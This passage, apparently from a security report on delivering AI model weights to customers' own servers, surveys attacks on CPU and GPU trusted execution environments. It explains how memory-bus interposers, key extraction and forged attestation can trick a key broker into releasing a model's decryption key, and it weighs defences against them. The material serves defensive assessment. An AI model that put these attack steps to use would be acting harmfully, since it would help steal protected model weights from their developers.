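Few researchers have directly targeted a model's weights. The best-known experiment, *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), used repeated ciphertext to attack neural networks running on a CPU protected by AMD's SEV. The host recorded how the encrypted memory changed while a network ran. A second neural network, trained for the purpose, then turned this record into a new set of weights.

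The attackers didn't need to know the network's structure or have valid inputs for it. They generated more than 8,000 sets of weights, which reached 77% to 97% accuracy on test data. The attack worked on several versions of PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, and on networks compiled into standalone programs. The generated weights behaved like the originals but weren't exact copies, though they could still help with further attacks, such as extracting training data.

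HyperTheft is weak evidence about large language models. Its second network has to produce a full set of weights, and nobody has shown that this works for hundreds of billions of weights. A large sealed model also does most of its arithmetic on a GPU, which the experiment didn't cover.

In *Heracles*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) also recovered kernel memory, cryptographic keys and passwords by having data encrypted again at chosen memory locations and comparing the ciphertexts. AMD's Zen 5 server processors offer an optional feature, ciphertext hiding, that stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory. A developer can require this feature, which should block software-only attacks such as HyperTheft. An interposer on the memory bus could still record the ciphertext. Mior worked with the feature switched on, because the attack had the PSP decrypt the memory.

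Recipients already hold the encrypted weights, so they need to steal only the key, which for AES-256 is 32 bytes long. If an attack leaked 1,000 bytes per second, reading 400 gigabytes of weights would take almost 13 years, but reading the key would take about 0.03 seconds. This makes Skyfall's disk key more worrying for sealed models than HyperTheft's approximate copies, even though the Skyfall experiment involved no AI model. The speed of stealing a key is also a reason to prefer the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design in which only the accelerator can obtain the key, provided the accelerator's own protection holds.

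### Patching and attesting again

Vendors can fix most software flaws, and attestation lets a developer require the fix. Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked to AMD on 3 August 2025. AMD released the first platform fix 115 days later, on 26 November, and disclosed the flaw publicly on 14 April 2026. AMD's bulletin lists the minimum security version that an attestation should show for each processor series. A developer can copy these minimums into its release policy.

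A recipient can't easily lie about the firmware version, because AMD's attestation key depends on it. A machine with old firmware normally can't produce the signature of a newer version. Fabricked also has to corrupt the table while the server is setting up SEV-SNP, so a recipient who learned of the attack while a model was running would have to restart the server and then the model. The restarted model would need its key again, and the broker would refuse to release it if the developer had already raised the minimum version.

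The recipient can still keep a machine on old firmware and attack it before the policy changes. If the model can restart offline with a saved decryption key, the recipient has until the lease expires, or longer if they can also roll back the lease record. A 30-day offline lease could give a recipient a month to try an attack with public code, such as Fabricked.

A developer can close this gap quickly only if recipients already have the fix. For Mior, AMD lists security firmware dated 12 August 2026, but it planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in December, the month after the attack became public. In the meantime, a developer could require the fix and lock out honest recipients whose server makers hadn't supplied it, or wait and leave its weights exposed. It should require the fix if a leak of the model would be dangerous.

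In March 2026 the researcher Mark Ermolov announced that he had extracted a root SGX key from Gemini Lake, a low-power Intel chip for consumer devices. The key comes from fuses in the chip, which no update can change, so the leak cannot be repaired. Nobody has shown the same attack on current server processors.

### Repair or failure

The chip vendors can reasonably argue that they have a record of fixing such flaws. Researchers usually report flaws privately, and vendors often release fixes before the details become public. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that requires physical access, which is outside the protections AMD promises, but AMD released updates for it anyway. New features such as ciphertext hiding can also block a whole class of attacks. Ordinary servers have serious flaws too, and they have no hardware barrier against their administrators.

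This case is strong for cloud customers. Their provider has little reason to attack them, and they can replace a leaked password or encryption key once the flaw is fixed. The developer of a sealed model can't fix a leak by replacing the weights, because the old ones keep working.

The fixes also came after long periods of exposure. Researchers demonstrated Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior on the same processor model, the EPYC 9135. AMD had no fix for Fabricked until November 2025 and had only just received the reports of BreakFAST and Staleus that September. Mior also works on firmware from before the Fabricked fix. A server with that processor and the latest firmware in September 2025 would therefore have passed attestation while open to four separate attacks, any of which could have exposed a sealed model's weights.

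Nobody has reported a recipient using these attacks to steal a sealed model, but a careful thief would have little reason to announce it, and the developer might never find out. A model loses commercial value as better ones appear, so a leak after two years may cost the developer little. But if the developer's concern is that the model helps people build weapons, the leaked copy will still do so then.

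## Attack experiments with physical access

AMD and Intel can repair most software flaws, but no update can remove a weakness in the circuits that encrypt a server's memory. Since December 2024, researchers have published five attacks that exploit this weakness, using equipment that costs between about $10 and $1,000. The recipient of a sealed model owns the server and can open it in private, whereas an outsider attacking a cloud customer would have to get the equipment into a guarded data centre.

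### Why server memory encryption repeats itself

A bench attacker can fit an interposer between a memory module and its socket on the motherboard, where only encrypted data passes.

Encryption only hides the data. To withstand interference, the processor must also notice when someone alters a stored value (integrity) or puts an old one back (freshness). Early SGX processors did both. They kept a counter $v$ for each block of memory and raised it at every write, so the ciphertext depended on the data $P$, its address $a$ and the counter:

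$$C = E_K(P, a, v)$$

The counters needed protection too, because an attacker could otherwise restore an old counter along with the old data. Intel arranged them in a tree whose top stayed inside the processor. If each node covers eight nodes below it and each block holds 64 bytes, the tree needs eight levels to cover 512 megabytes and twelve to cover a terabyte. The processor may have to fetch several nodes to verify one block, and the tree takes up memory.

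Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, explain that Intel gave up these guarantees to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Its server processors leave out the counter:

$$C = E_K(P, a)$$

Like AMD's, this encryption is deterministic. Writing the same value to the same address produces the same ciphertext until a restart changes the key.

Suppose a program writes the four digits of a secret number, 0110, one after another to the same address. With made-up ciphertexts, an interposer might record this:

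| Digit written | Ciphertext with a counter | Ciphertext without a counter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5E | 9C |
| 1 | B3 | 41 |
| 1 | 07 | 41 |
| 0 | D8 | 9C |

An observer learns nothing when the counter is used, but without it they can tell that the number is either 0110 or 1001. If they can get the program to write a known 0 to that address, they learn that 9C stands for 0 and can read the rest. An attacker who can also write to memory can put 9C back after the program changes a 0 to a 1, and the processor will decrypt it as a valid 0.

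The comparison works only for data stored at the same address. Intel (2022) explains that its cipher depends on the physical address, so a block moved to another address decrypts to garbage.

The observer also needs data with few possible values, which makes the weights a poor target. At two bytes per weight, a 16-byte block holds eight weights, and exact repeats are too rare for the observer to build a useful dictionary. Cryptographic software is a much better target because it often handles a secret key in small pieces that can each take only a few values. Wilke likewise concludes, in a doctoral thesis on SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, that deterministic encryption without integrity or freshness leaks information about the data.

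### Three cheap attacks on older servers

BadRAM, which a team including researchers at KU Leuven published in December 2024, used a memory module that reported a false size to the processor. As a result, two addresses led to the same piece of memory, and the host could use one of them to replace data that SEV-SNP protected at the other. The researchers used this to make an altered virtual machine pass attestation. The equipment cost $10, according to SecurityWeek. Some memory modules allow an attacker to falsify the size from software, without opening the server.

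AMD and Intel responded with software that checks for such duplicate addresses when the server starts. KU Leuven researchers then built Battering RAM, an interposer that behaves normally during startup and begins redirecting addresses later (The Hacker News, 2025). KU Leuven put its cost at less than 50 euros. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, the attack can read and write plaintext in SGX enclaves and falsify attestation for AMD virtual machines.

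WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, is a passive attack. The researchers used it to recover a signing key from an SGX machine and could then forge attestations that Intel's verification software accepted. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says this took less than 45 minutes.

| Attack | Made public | Equipment cost | Memory type | Systems attacked | Most serious result |
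|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | December 2024 | About $10 | DDR4 and DDR5 | AMD SEV-SNP | False attestation |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | About $50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to enclave memory, false attestation |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Extracted attestation key |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Extracted Intel attestation key |
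| DDRop | September 2026 | Under $200 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | False attestation on Intel TDX |

DDR5 succeeded DDR4 as the standard server memory. A developer could have defended against Battering RAM and WireTap by refusing to release keys to DDR4 machines, and few recipients would have minded, because the servers that run the largest models mostly use DDR5. That defense is no longer enough, because the last two attacks work on DDR5.

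### TEE.fail and the borrowed GPU

Earlier research estimated that equipment for monitoring a memory bus cost around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues monitored one for under $1,000 with second-hand parts and simple tools, on DDR5 servers with recent Intel and AMD processors. The attack takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), and also requires control of the operating system's kernel, which every recipient has.

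On Intel machines, attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on one small enclave that Intel signs. The enclave holds the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign attestation reports. To create a signature, the enclave multiplies a public value by a one-time secret number $k$. To save time, it processes $k$ a few digits at a time and looks up each partial result in a table. The table's contents are public, so the researchers could build a dictionary of their ciphertexts. By matching memory traffic against the dictionary, they could tell which entries the enclave used and work out $k$.

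In the usual signature scheme of this type, ECDSA, anyone who knows $k$ can work out the private key $d$. A signature consists of two public numbers, $r$ and $s$, calculated from $k$, $d$ and a hash $h$ of the message. The second is

$$s = k^{-1}(h + rd) \bmod n$$

where $n$ is a public constant. Rearranged, this gives

$$d = r^{-1}(sk - h) \bmod n$$

The researchers needed only one signature to extract the key. They then used the key to certify their own attestation keys, which let them sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. The key came from a machine that Intel's system listed as "UpToDate", so a release policy that required every available patch would have accepted the forged reports.

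Chuang and colleagues also extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD Zen 5 processor with ciphertext hiding enabled. The keys belonged to an application, not to AMD's attestation system, so the AMD result is less far-reaching than the Intel one. However, a sealed model's virtual machine also handles keys in memory.

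The researchers defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation without attacking the GPU itself. NVIDIA's design relies on software inside the CPU's confidential virtual machine to check that the GPU report comes from the same computer. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers calling such virtual machines the "trust anchor" of NVIDIA's system. Someone who can forge the CPU's report doesn't need to run that software, so they can present the forgery alongside a genuine report from a properly configured GPU elsewhere.

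Chuang and colleagues tested this on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software in TDX virtual machines. They presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE. A user of the chat interface would have received valid evidence that their prompts were private, even though the operator could read them.

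### DDRop and the writes that never arrive

TEE.fail monitored traffic on the memory bus, but it had to slow the memory down, which someone inspecting the machine could notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an interposer that runs at full DDR5 speed and interferes with the traffic. The paper lists parts at $159 per device for a batch of ten, excluding labour and research. The researchers have published the designs and firmware, so the next attacker can skip most of the research.

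DDRop makes a memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it. The old value stays in place, and the processor later reads it as if it were new. The old value still decrypts correctly because it is valid ciphertext for that address.

The researchers' attack on TDX targets the tables that determine which parts of physical memory each virtual machine can reach. When Intel's trusted firmware adds a page to one of these tables, it first fills the page with empty entries. If the interposer drops those writes, the page keeps whatever the attacker arranged to have there beforehand. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any address in memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this step works every time.

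They used this access in two ways, and the difference matters for sealed models.

In one experiment, the researchers attacked a victim's running virtual machine by switching on its debug mode, which lets the host read everything in its memory. They couldn't write a chosen value into the victim's settings because the victim's data uses a different encryption key, so whatever they wrote decrypted to random noise. That noise had a 50% chance of setting the debug bit. Once the bit was set, they could copy the memory in readable form and restore the original settings, and the victim's attestation still looked normal. This attack works only in TDX's default mode, logical integrity. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers also demonstrated reading a victim's memory only in that mode.

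In the other experiment, the researchers started their own virtual machine with software of their choice and overwrote its recorded launch measurement with that of a trusted program. They could write exact values because the settings belonged to their own machine and used its key. Intel's firmware then issued a valid report with the false measurement. The attack works in both the default mode and the stronger cryptographic integrity mode.

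DDRop also interferes with protected virtual machines on AMD processors, but the researchers describe the forged launch measurement only for Intel TDX. This gives developers little reassurance about AMD, because BadRAM and Battering RAM both led to false attestations there.

### From a false report to the weights

A recipient already has the encrypted files and needs only the decryption key, which the key broker will send to anyone with acceptable evidence.

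A recipient using TEE.fail can write this evidence themselves and sign it with a forged attestation key. They fill in the approved measurement, copy the nonce from the broker's request, and insert their own transport key. If the policy requires a GPU report, they can get one from the GPU in their own server.

The forgery passes all the broker's checks, so the broker encrypts the decryption key under the recipient's transport key and sends it. The recipient can then decrypt the weights on any computer, and never has to open a chip. With DDRop, Intel's firmware signs the false report, so the recipient doesn't need to steal an attestation key, and the evidence the broker receives is equally convincing.

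The developer's log would show an ordinary start by a paying customer. If the recipient keeps using the sealed model normally, the developer may never have a reason to investigate.

Nobody has published such an attack on a sealed model, but WireTap describes a very similar one on Secret Network, a blockchain whose computers share a secret seed that lets them process private data. Each new computer must pass SGX attestation before it receives the seed. The researchers joined the network's test version with a forged attestation and received the seed. A key broker likewise checks attestation before it releases a model's decryption key.

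In the TEE.fail experiments, Chuang and colleagues obtained Secret Network's master key by a different route. They used the interposer to extract a private key from the network's own enclave, which gave them the master key without attacking the attestation system. An attested program's secrets can therefore be stolen even if the vendor's attestation keys are perfectly protected. The same risk applies to any sealed model whose decryption key passes through the CPU's memory.

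In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported no known use of TEE.fail outside research. As with the software attacks, the lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has used it.

### What AMD and Intel say

Neither vendor disputes the findings. On 28 October 2025, AMD wrote in its bulletin on TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it "does not plan to provide mitigations since physical vector attacks are out of scope" for SEV-SNP. Intel wrote the same day in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" for physical attacks of this type. Intel had taken that position on WireTap and Battering RAM a few weeks earlier.

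The vendors sometimes respond to attacks they consider out of scope. Both added startup checks after BadRAM. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes AMD's approach as selective, with fixes for certain aspects of the memory attacks. A vendor may block an attack it never promised to stop if software can do so with little effort. But Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine, and they expect interposers to keep working for the foreseeable future.

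Excluding physical attacks is defensible for the product that AMD and Intel mainly sell. Google, which reviewed TDX for security flaws, describes Intel's threat model as mainly concerned with a malicious host environment, such as the hypervisor, operating system and motherboard firmware. In a cloud, the provider's guards and cameras protect against physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues object that many applications use TEEs precisely to avoid having to trust the operator. A sealed model is one such application, and its developer is relying on protection that the vendors have said in writing they don't provide.

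*Confidential Computing*, by Bertani et al., cites a broader aim of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, which is to make an attack by a machine's owner not "economically or logically viable". These attacks are cheap enough that the aim is far from met. If a recipient paid $300,000 for a server, a $159 interposer would add about 0.05% to the bill. Skilled labour would cost much more, but still very little compared with training a leading model.

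Vendors count heavily on a cooperative owner, as Intel's reply to another discovery shows. After a researcher extracted a root SGX key from a Gemini Lake chip, Intel (2026) responded that such tests used machines that were in the researcher's physical possession and lacked the latest fixes and the recommended write protection. This is a fair reason for most customers not to worry, but the recipient of a sealed model also has physical possession and decides whether to install fixes on any spare machine bought to practice the attack on.

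### Stronger integrity checks

TDX's cryptographic integrity mode is the closest thing to an existing fix. Intel has recommended it as additional protection against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM. Intel (2026) explains that in this mode the processor stores a 28-bit check value with each block of memory, calculated from the ciphertext, the address, some ownership information and a secret key. A random forgery would pass about once in 268 million attempts, and data from another virtual machine fails the check because that machine uses a different key.

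The check value doesn't include a counter, so an old block and its old check value are still valid at the same address. That is why DDRop can forge a launch measurement in this mode. The mode also doesn't stop TEE.fail, because an interposer that only reads memory traffic never triggers a check.

A developer should still require cryptographic integrity where it can, because it would protect a running model from DDRop's debugging attack. But the recipient would have little reason to attack the running model, since they can obtain the decryption key with a forged measurement. Cryptographic integrity also makes the server less reliable, because the check values occupy memory that would otherwise help to correct errors.

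Developers can also rewrite their own software so that secret values never repeat in memory, for example by combining them with fresh random numbers before each write. According to The Hacker News, the TEE.fail researchers expect such countermeasures to be expensive. They would also leave gaps, because developers don't control the code in Intel's signing enclave, and randomising data doesn't stop someone from dropping a write.

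### Guarded buildings and lists of machines

Both vendors' positions imply that the server should be kept somewhere physically secure. After TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began checking that a TEE was in a known cloud data centre. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses the same problem for confidential virtual machines. This approach works if the people guarding the building are independent of the attacker, which they are not when the recipient is the attacker and the server is on its own premises.

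A developer could instead require the recipient to place its server in a data centre run by a third company. The recipient would own the machine and keep its prompts private from the developer, but couldn't open the server unsupervised. This protects the weights better against a commercial customer, but makes sealed delivery less attractive, especially to hospitals and armed forces that want the hardware in their own buildings. The arrangement is much weaker against a government, which can order a data centre on its territory to let its technicians in. De Meulemeester and colleagues list access compelled by law enforcement among the ways someone could install their device.

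Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter option, in which the key broker accepts only particular processors known to be in secure places. Even if those places aren't secure, this restriction is important for a sealed model because it makes keys from unlisted processors useless, so the developer has to worry only about its actual recipients. Otherwise, a key stolen from any Intel server of an approved type could unlock every model whose policy accepts that type, and the thief would need only a copy of the encrypted weights, even if they weren't a customer. The WireTap paper similarly recommends that blockchain networks stop admitting arbitrary machines as trusted.

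A register can't stop recipients from attacking their own machines, which have to be listed on it. It may help trace a leak afterwards, since each recipient could receive a separately encrypted copy of the weights and the broker's log would link every key release to one processor. But forged and honest requests look alike in the log, and the decrypted weights are the same for every recipient, so a leaked copy doesn't show who leaked it.

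*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack on AMD's Milan processors, an older generation of EPYC. The attack extracts the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys, and an attacker with the seed can derive the key for any firmware version. Even without opening the server, a recipient could then make it pass as fully updated, under the identity of a listed chip. A developer should therefore leave Milan processors off its register.

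### Enclosures that detect tampering

The remaining physical defence is to make the server itself difficult to open. A tamper-evident enclosure has seals that show whether someone has opened it, but an inspector has to check them. A recipient could copy the weights the day after an inspection, and by the next one it would be too late to recover them. The seals would still give a company a reason not to open the server, because a broken seal could lead to a lawsuit or the loss of access to future models. An intelligence agency has less to fear from these consequences and is more likely to be able to replace a seal convincingly.

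An enclosure that responds to tampering is better. The hardware security modules that banks use to protect payment keys can contain sensors and wire meshes that erase the keys when someone drills through the case. This defence works even when the owner is the adversary, because it destroys the secret before the attacker can reach it. It also corresponds to a TEE with protections against physical attack, the first condition the RAND report set for its fourth security level.

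Such modules are small and use little power. An eight-GPU server can draw about 10 kilowatts, and nearly all of that turns into heat that must leave the enclosure through openings or cooling pipes. Technicians also need to replace failed memory modules and power supplies. A bump or a flat battery could erase the keys and stop an honest recipient's model. Enclosing only the CPU and its memory would be more practical, but the connection to the GPUs would have to pass through the enclosure.

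An enclosure also has to be combined with a register. Otherwise the recipient could buy an unprotected server with the same type of processor, extract its attestation key, and use that to request the decryption key. If the broker accepts only processors that the developer has sealed into enclosures, the recipient has to get past the sensors. Of the physical defences available with today's chips, this combination looks strongest against a recipient with a bench attacker's skills. None of the five memory attacks was tried against it, so nobody knows how much it would add to the cost of an attack.

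### Changing the memory or avoiding it

Future processors could again detect replayed data without the large trees of counters that early SGX used. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes adding a little security logic to some of the chips on each memory module. The processor and the module would keep matching counters and use them to encrypt the check values they exchange. If an attacker replayed old data, its check value would be encrypted with an outdated count and would not match. The researchers expect a negligible effect on speed.

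The proposal is aimed at replay, but it would probably also expose a dropped write, because the two counters would no longer match. It protects the check values but doesn't change how the data is encrypted, so an observer might still match repeated ciphertexts, as in TEE.fail. Protecting against both kinds of attack also requires fresh encryption for every write. Chuang and colleagues say that combining this with large memories needs more research.

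Another approach is to keep the decryption key out of the CPU's memory. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic that does this, the broker would rely on the accelerator's own attestation and encrypt the key so that only the accelerator could obtain it. A forged Intel report then wouldn't give an attacker the key, and an interposer on the server's memory would record only encrypted weights. NVIDIA's present system doesn't work this way, because its GPUs depend on the CPU's confidential virtual machine. The change would also make security depend entirely on the accelerator, whose memory an attacker may be able to probe as well.

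These two approaches could withstand a hostile recipient without guards or inspectors, but both need new hardware. They would protect a model only if its developer stopped releasing keys to older machines, because a recipient planning to steal the weights would otherwise buy a server vulnerable to TEE.fail or DDRop.

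## Security studies of GPU confidential mode

Keeping the decryption key out of the CPU helps only if the GPU can protect what it receives. That includes all the weights of a large model, which stay in GPU memory in usable form for as long as the server runs.

### How the GPU proves what it is running

The GPU's other protections depend on its root of trust, which consists of the identity key burned into the chip and startup code that nobody can change after manufacture. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, says that NVIDIA destroys all other copies of each H100's key. If so, a thief who broke into NVIDIA couldn't steal the keys of chips already sold.

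The GPU then boots in stages, and each stage checks NVIDIA's signature on the next stage's firmware before running it. People outside NVIDIA know the order of these stages mainly from *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an early version of *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. On an H100, a small security processor starts first and verifies the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU and agrees on session keys with the driver. Another processor, SEC2, handles signed commands and erases memory.

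Old firmware with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the developer also needs the attestation report. The GPU derives its attestation key partly from measurements of its firmware. The report has room for 64 measurements. According to *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), these cover the fuses that control debugging, the firmware, the firewall settings and the GPU's mode. Some measurements can change while the GPU runs, so a developer can learn more by requesting a new report at each lease renewal.

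NVIDIA considered it impractical to measure every register and all of the memory for the attestation report, so it chose the registers most important for security. An attack that changed only unmeasured state would not show up in the report.

### The protected region

In confidential mode, the firmware reserves most of the GPU's memory (90%, for example) as a protected region. NVIDIA got the idea from a feature that stops people from copying films while a GPU plays them. Firewalls block the CPU and other GPUs from reading the region. The units that do the model's arithmetic can't write outside the region, and the engines that copy data out must encrypt the data first.

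A recipient can't switch off confidential mode and read what remains, because the required reset locks the memory until the firmware has erased it.

These are all access controls. They determine which parts of the computer can request the weights, but they don't encrypt the weights in the memory chips.

### Whether the memory is encrypted

*CloakLM* describes the weights in GPU memory as plaintext, even in confidential mode, but some vendors say that data on the GPU is encrypted. Spheron, a cloud company, says that the H100 and newer GPUs encrypt every write to memory. Supermicro's *Secure AI* says that code and data on Blackwell GPUs remain encrypted during computation.

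*CloakLM* is right about Hopper. NVIDIA's engineers have written that the H100's memory is not encrypted, because they consider it safe from common tools such as interposers. The vendors may have confused encrypting data on its way to the GPU with encrypting data stored there.

In its release notes, NVIDIA (2025) says that one Blackwell GPU, the RTX PRO 6000, encrypts traffic to its external memory chips, but makes no such statement about another, the B200.

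| GPU | Location of the memory | Protection of stored weights |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | Inside the GPU package | Access control only |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Inside the GPU package | Access control, and probably no encryption |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | Separate chips on the circuit board | Access control and encryption |
| Rubin | Inside the GPU package | Access control, with encryption unconfirmed |

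NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises that Rubin will protect GPU memory, which could mean either method. NVIDIA also says that Rubin extends confidential computing across a whole rack of 72 GPUs, but a larger protected area doesn't imply encrypted memory. Encryption would have to keep up with Rubin's memory speed, which VentureBeat gives as about 22 terabytes per second per GPU. A developer that needs encrypted memory should ask NVIDIA to confirm in writing whether Rubin provides it.

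NVIDIA tested its Fortanix design on a server that uses the RTX PRO 6000 GPU. NVIDIA doesn't say in its release notes whether the GPU's memory encryption guarantees freshness, which server CPUs no longer provide. The GPU's memory chips are soldered to the board, so an attacker can't simply insert an interposer into a socket.

### Probing memory inside the package

The H100 and B200 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. The H100 uses five stacks, each with 1,024 data connections about 55 micrometres apart, roughly the width of a hair. A DDR5 memory module has 64 main data connections and plugs into a socket.

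To read HBM directly, an attacker would have to open the package, reach these connections and keep the GPU working. Gu and colleagues say that NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks as highly impractical. *CloakLM* bases its warning on their paper, and neither paper reports a probing experiment. Plaintext in HBM is a weakness in the design, but the evidence doesn't show that anyone can exploit it.

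The recipient of a sealed model would have some advantages in attacking it. The weights never change, and the GPU rereads most or all of them for each piece of text it generates, so an attacker who could reach only a few connections at a time might combine many recordings. If the model was spread over eight GPUs, the recipient might need to open only one, because the recipient's hypervisor assigns the GPUs and could perhaps give the opened one a different share of the model at each restart.

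This is still work for a laboratory attacker. A recipient with less skill would do better to forge an attestation, as in TEE.fail.

### Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University did the most detailed outside study of GPU confidential mode. They could read the source code of only one part of NVIDIA's system, the driver's kernel module. They modified it to record what passed between the confidential virtual machine and an H100, and replaced a cryptographic library to see which keys the closed software used. To learn about the firmware, they had to rely on patents, talks and forum posts, which sometimes disagreed. In NVIDIA's patents, for example, the SEC2 processor produces the attestation report, but in an NVIDIA presentation a different processor does.

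The researchers first tested the firewall by making about 4.2 million reads of the GPU's control registers from the host. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02% (1,042 registers) in confidential mode. NVIDIA doesn't document what these registers do, so the researchers couldn't tell whether any of them reveal something useful.

They also counted 44 session keys and examined six kinds of traffic between the driver and the GPU:

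| Traffic | What the host can see or change | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Management commands | Unencrypted headers and queue positions | Reveals activity, and might let the host repeat, reorder or skip commands |
| Transfers through the GPU System Processor | How long each transfer takes | Separates large transfers from small ones |
| Reports of memory errors | A counter that moves with each error | Reveals when errors occur |
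| Movement of memory between CPU and GPU | Unprotected queue data in the setup channel | Might redirect the GPU to other commands, but SEC2 rejects altered ones |
| Memory erasure | Signed but unencrypted commands, and unprotected completion signals | Reveals erasures, and might let the host fake a completion signal |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on GPUs | Unknown | Unknown |

The management commands show how such a leak works. The driver and GPU exchange these commands through a queue in ordinary memory, where a table lists the address of each part of the queue. The table's first entry is its own address, so the host can find the table by looking for a page of memory that contains its own address, and can then watch the queue. Each command's unencrypted header gives its length, from which the host can sometimes infer the command's type.

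None of this recovered a model's weights or a user's prompt. The researchers also didn't demonstrate a complete attack with any of the possible manipulations.

The last row matters most for sealed models because the weights, which a thief would most want to read, travel to the GPU through CUDA. It is also where the best outside study has the least evidence. Gu and colleagues could see CUDA fetch encryption keys, but the code that moves the data is closed, so they had to use the requirements of a secure design to infer how it probably protects the weights.

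The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team, and their paper mentions no reply. They note that newer drivers use separate keys for memory erasure, while older ones reused a key from another channel. NVIDIA may have made this change independently of the report. The newer drivers still did not use the encryption key for memory erasure, so the commands remained readable.

### CloakLM's scattered weights

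*CloakLM* makes model weights harder to interpret if an attacker reads GPU memory. Software that runs language models usually puts the parts of each layer next to one another, in order. *CloakLM* loads the layers in random order and scatters their 2-megabyte pages across the GPU's memory. The GPU's page tables record where each page is, so the weights can still be found and the model's answers don't change. *CloakLM* also sends meaningless data over the PCIe link to slow down anyone copying memory through it.

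*CloakLM* tests its method against an attack that dumps GPU memory and tries different arrangements of the contents until the model gives a known correct answer. The attack rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model in about eight hours. With the method in place, it could not rebuild a 64-megabyte piece in the same time.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B's memory in contiguous pages | Falls from 91.41% to 2.38% |
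| Time to scatter the pages | About 1.5 seconds per GPU |
| Effect on answering speed | None measurable with one shuffle at startup |
| Extra loading time from the PCIe traffic | About 1.1 seconds per gigabyte |
| Time for an attacker to copy 48 gigabytes | Rises from about 45 seconds to over 8 minutes |

The method has low overhead but offers little protection against a recipient, because eight minutes is no obstacle to someone who owns the server. It also assumes that the attacker can't see the page tables. GPUs normally keep these in their own memory, so a complete copy of that memory would probably include the map needed to put the weights back in order.

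Even without the map, trying every arrangement is a poor way to attack. A 64-megabyte piece has 32 pages, which can be arranged in

$$32! \approx 2.6 \times 10^{35}$$

ways. But each page still contains about a million intact weights, and pages from the same layer are likely to have similar statistics. An attacker could look for neighbouring pages in pairs, as with a jigsaw puzzle. An 8-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight fills about 8,000 pages, which gives only

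$$8{,}000 \times 7{,}999 \approx 64 \text{ million}$$

ordered pairs to compare. If the developer had built the sealed model from a published one, the attacker could also match pages against the published weights. The *CloakLM* experiments tried neither approach.

*CloakLM*'s tests also didn't use confidential mode or HBM. The L40S cards it tested use GDDR6, a type of memory on separate chips, although the paper describes them as having HBM. *CloakLM* trusts the computer's operating system, so for a sealed model it would have to run inside the confidential virtual machine. It could be a low-overhead extra obstacle there, but a developer shouldn't count on it to keep the weights secret.

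### Timing, traffic and performance counters

A recipient can also learn about a model without reading its memory. Performance counters record events such as memory accesses, and programmers use them to find out why a program is slow. In 2018, Naghibijouybari and colleagues used such counters to estimate how many neurons a network had. NVIDIA disables the counters in full confidential mode because of leaks like this.

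The recipient of a sealed model could learn more from counters than an ordinary spy could, because the recipient can choose and repeat the prompts. For example, in a model that uses different groups of weights for different inputs, the counters might show which prompts use the same group. This would reveal something about the design, which the developer may regard as a trade secret, but far less than a copy of the weights would.

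NVIDIA's sources conflict on CC-DevTools, the mode that turns the counters back on. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that encryption stays active, but according to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud's slides, the protections are off. A developer should refuse this mode in either case.

Disabling counters doesn't hide the size and timing of encrypted transfers. Gu and colleagues timed 4,394 transfers and found that 4,096-byte transfers took noticeably longer than transfers of 256 bytes or less. They suggest making all transfers take the same time or adding random delays. Transfer timing might reveal the sizes of a sealed model's layers as they load, but it contains far too little information to reconstruct billions of weights.

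A recipient could also record the encrypted traffic for months. NVIDIA warned in its 2025 release notes that its eight-GPU Hopper mode couldn't change session keys during use, which gives an attacker more data encrypted under the same key. Even then, breaking the encryption would be extremely difficult, and a developer can limit the amount of data by restarting the virtual machine regularly.

Measurements from outside the chip are more worrying because NVIDIA can't switch them off. The BarraCUDA attack recovered neural-network weights from small NVIDIA Jetson modules by recording their electromagnetic emissions. A data-centre GPU does far more calculations at once, which makes its emissions harder to separate, but the recipient can open the server, attach probes and run the same prompt millions of times. Any assessment of GPU confidential mode for sealed models should test whether weights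 can be recovered this way.

### What GPUThor and other Rowhammer attacks imply
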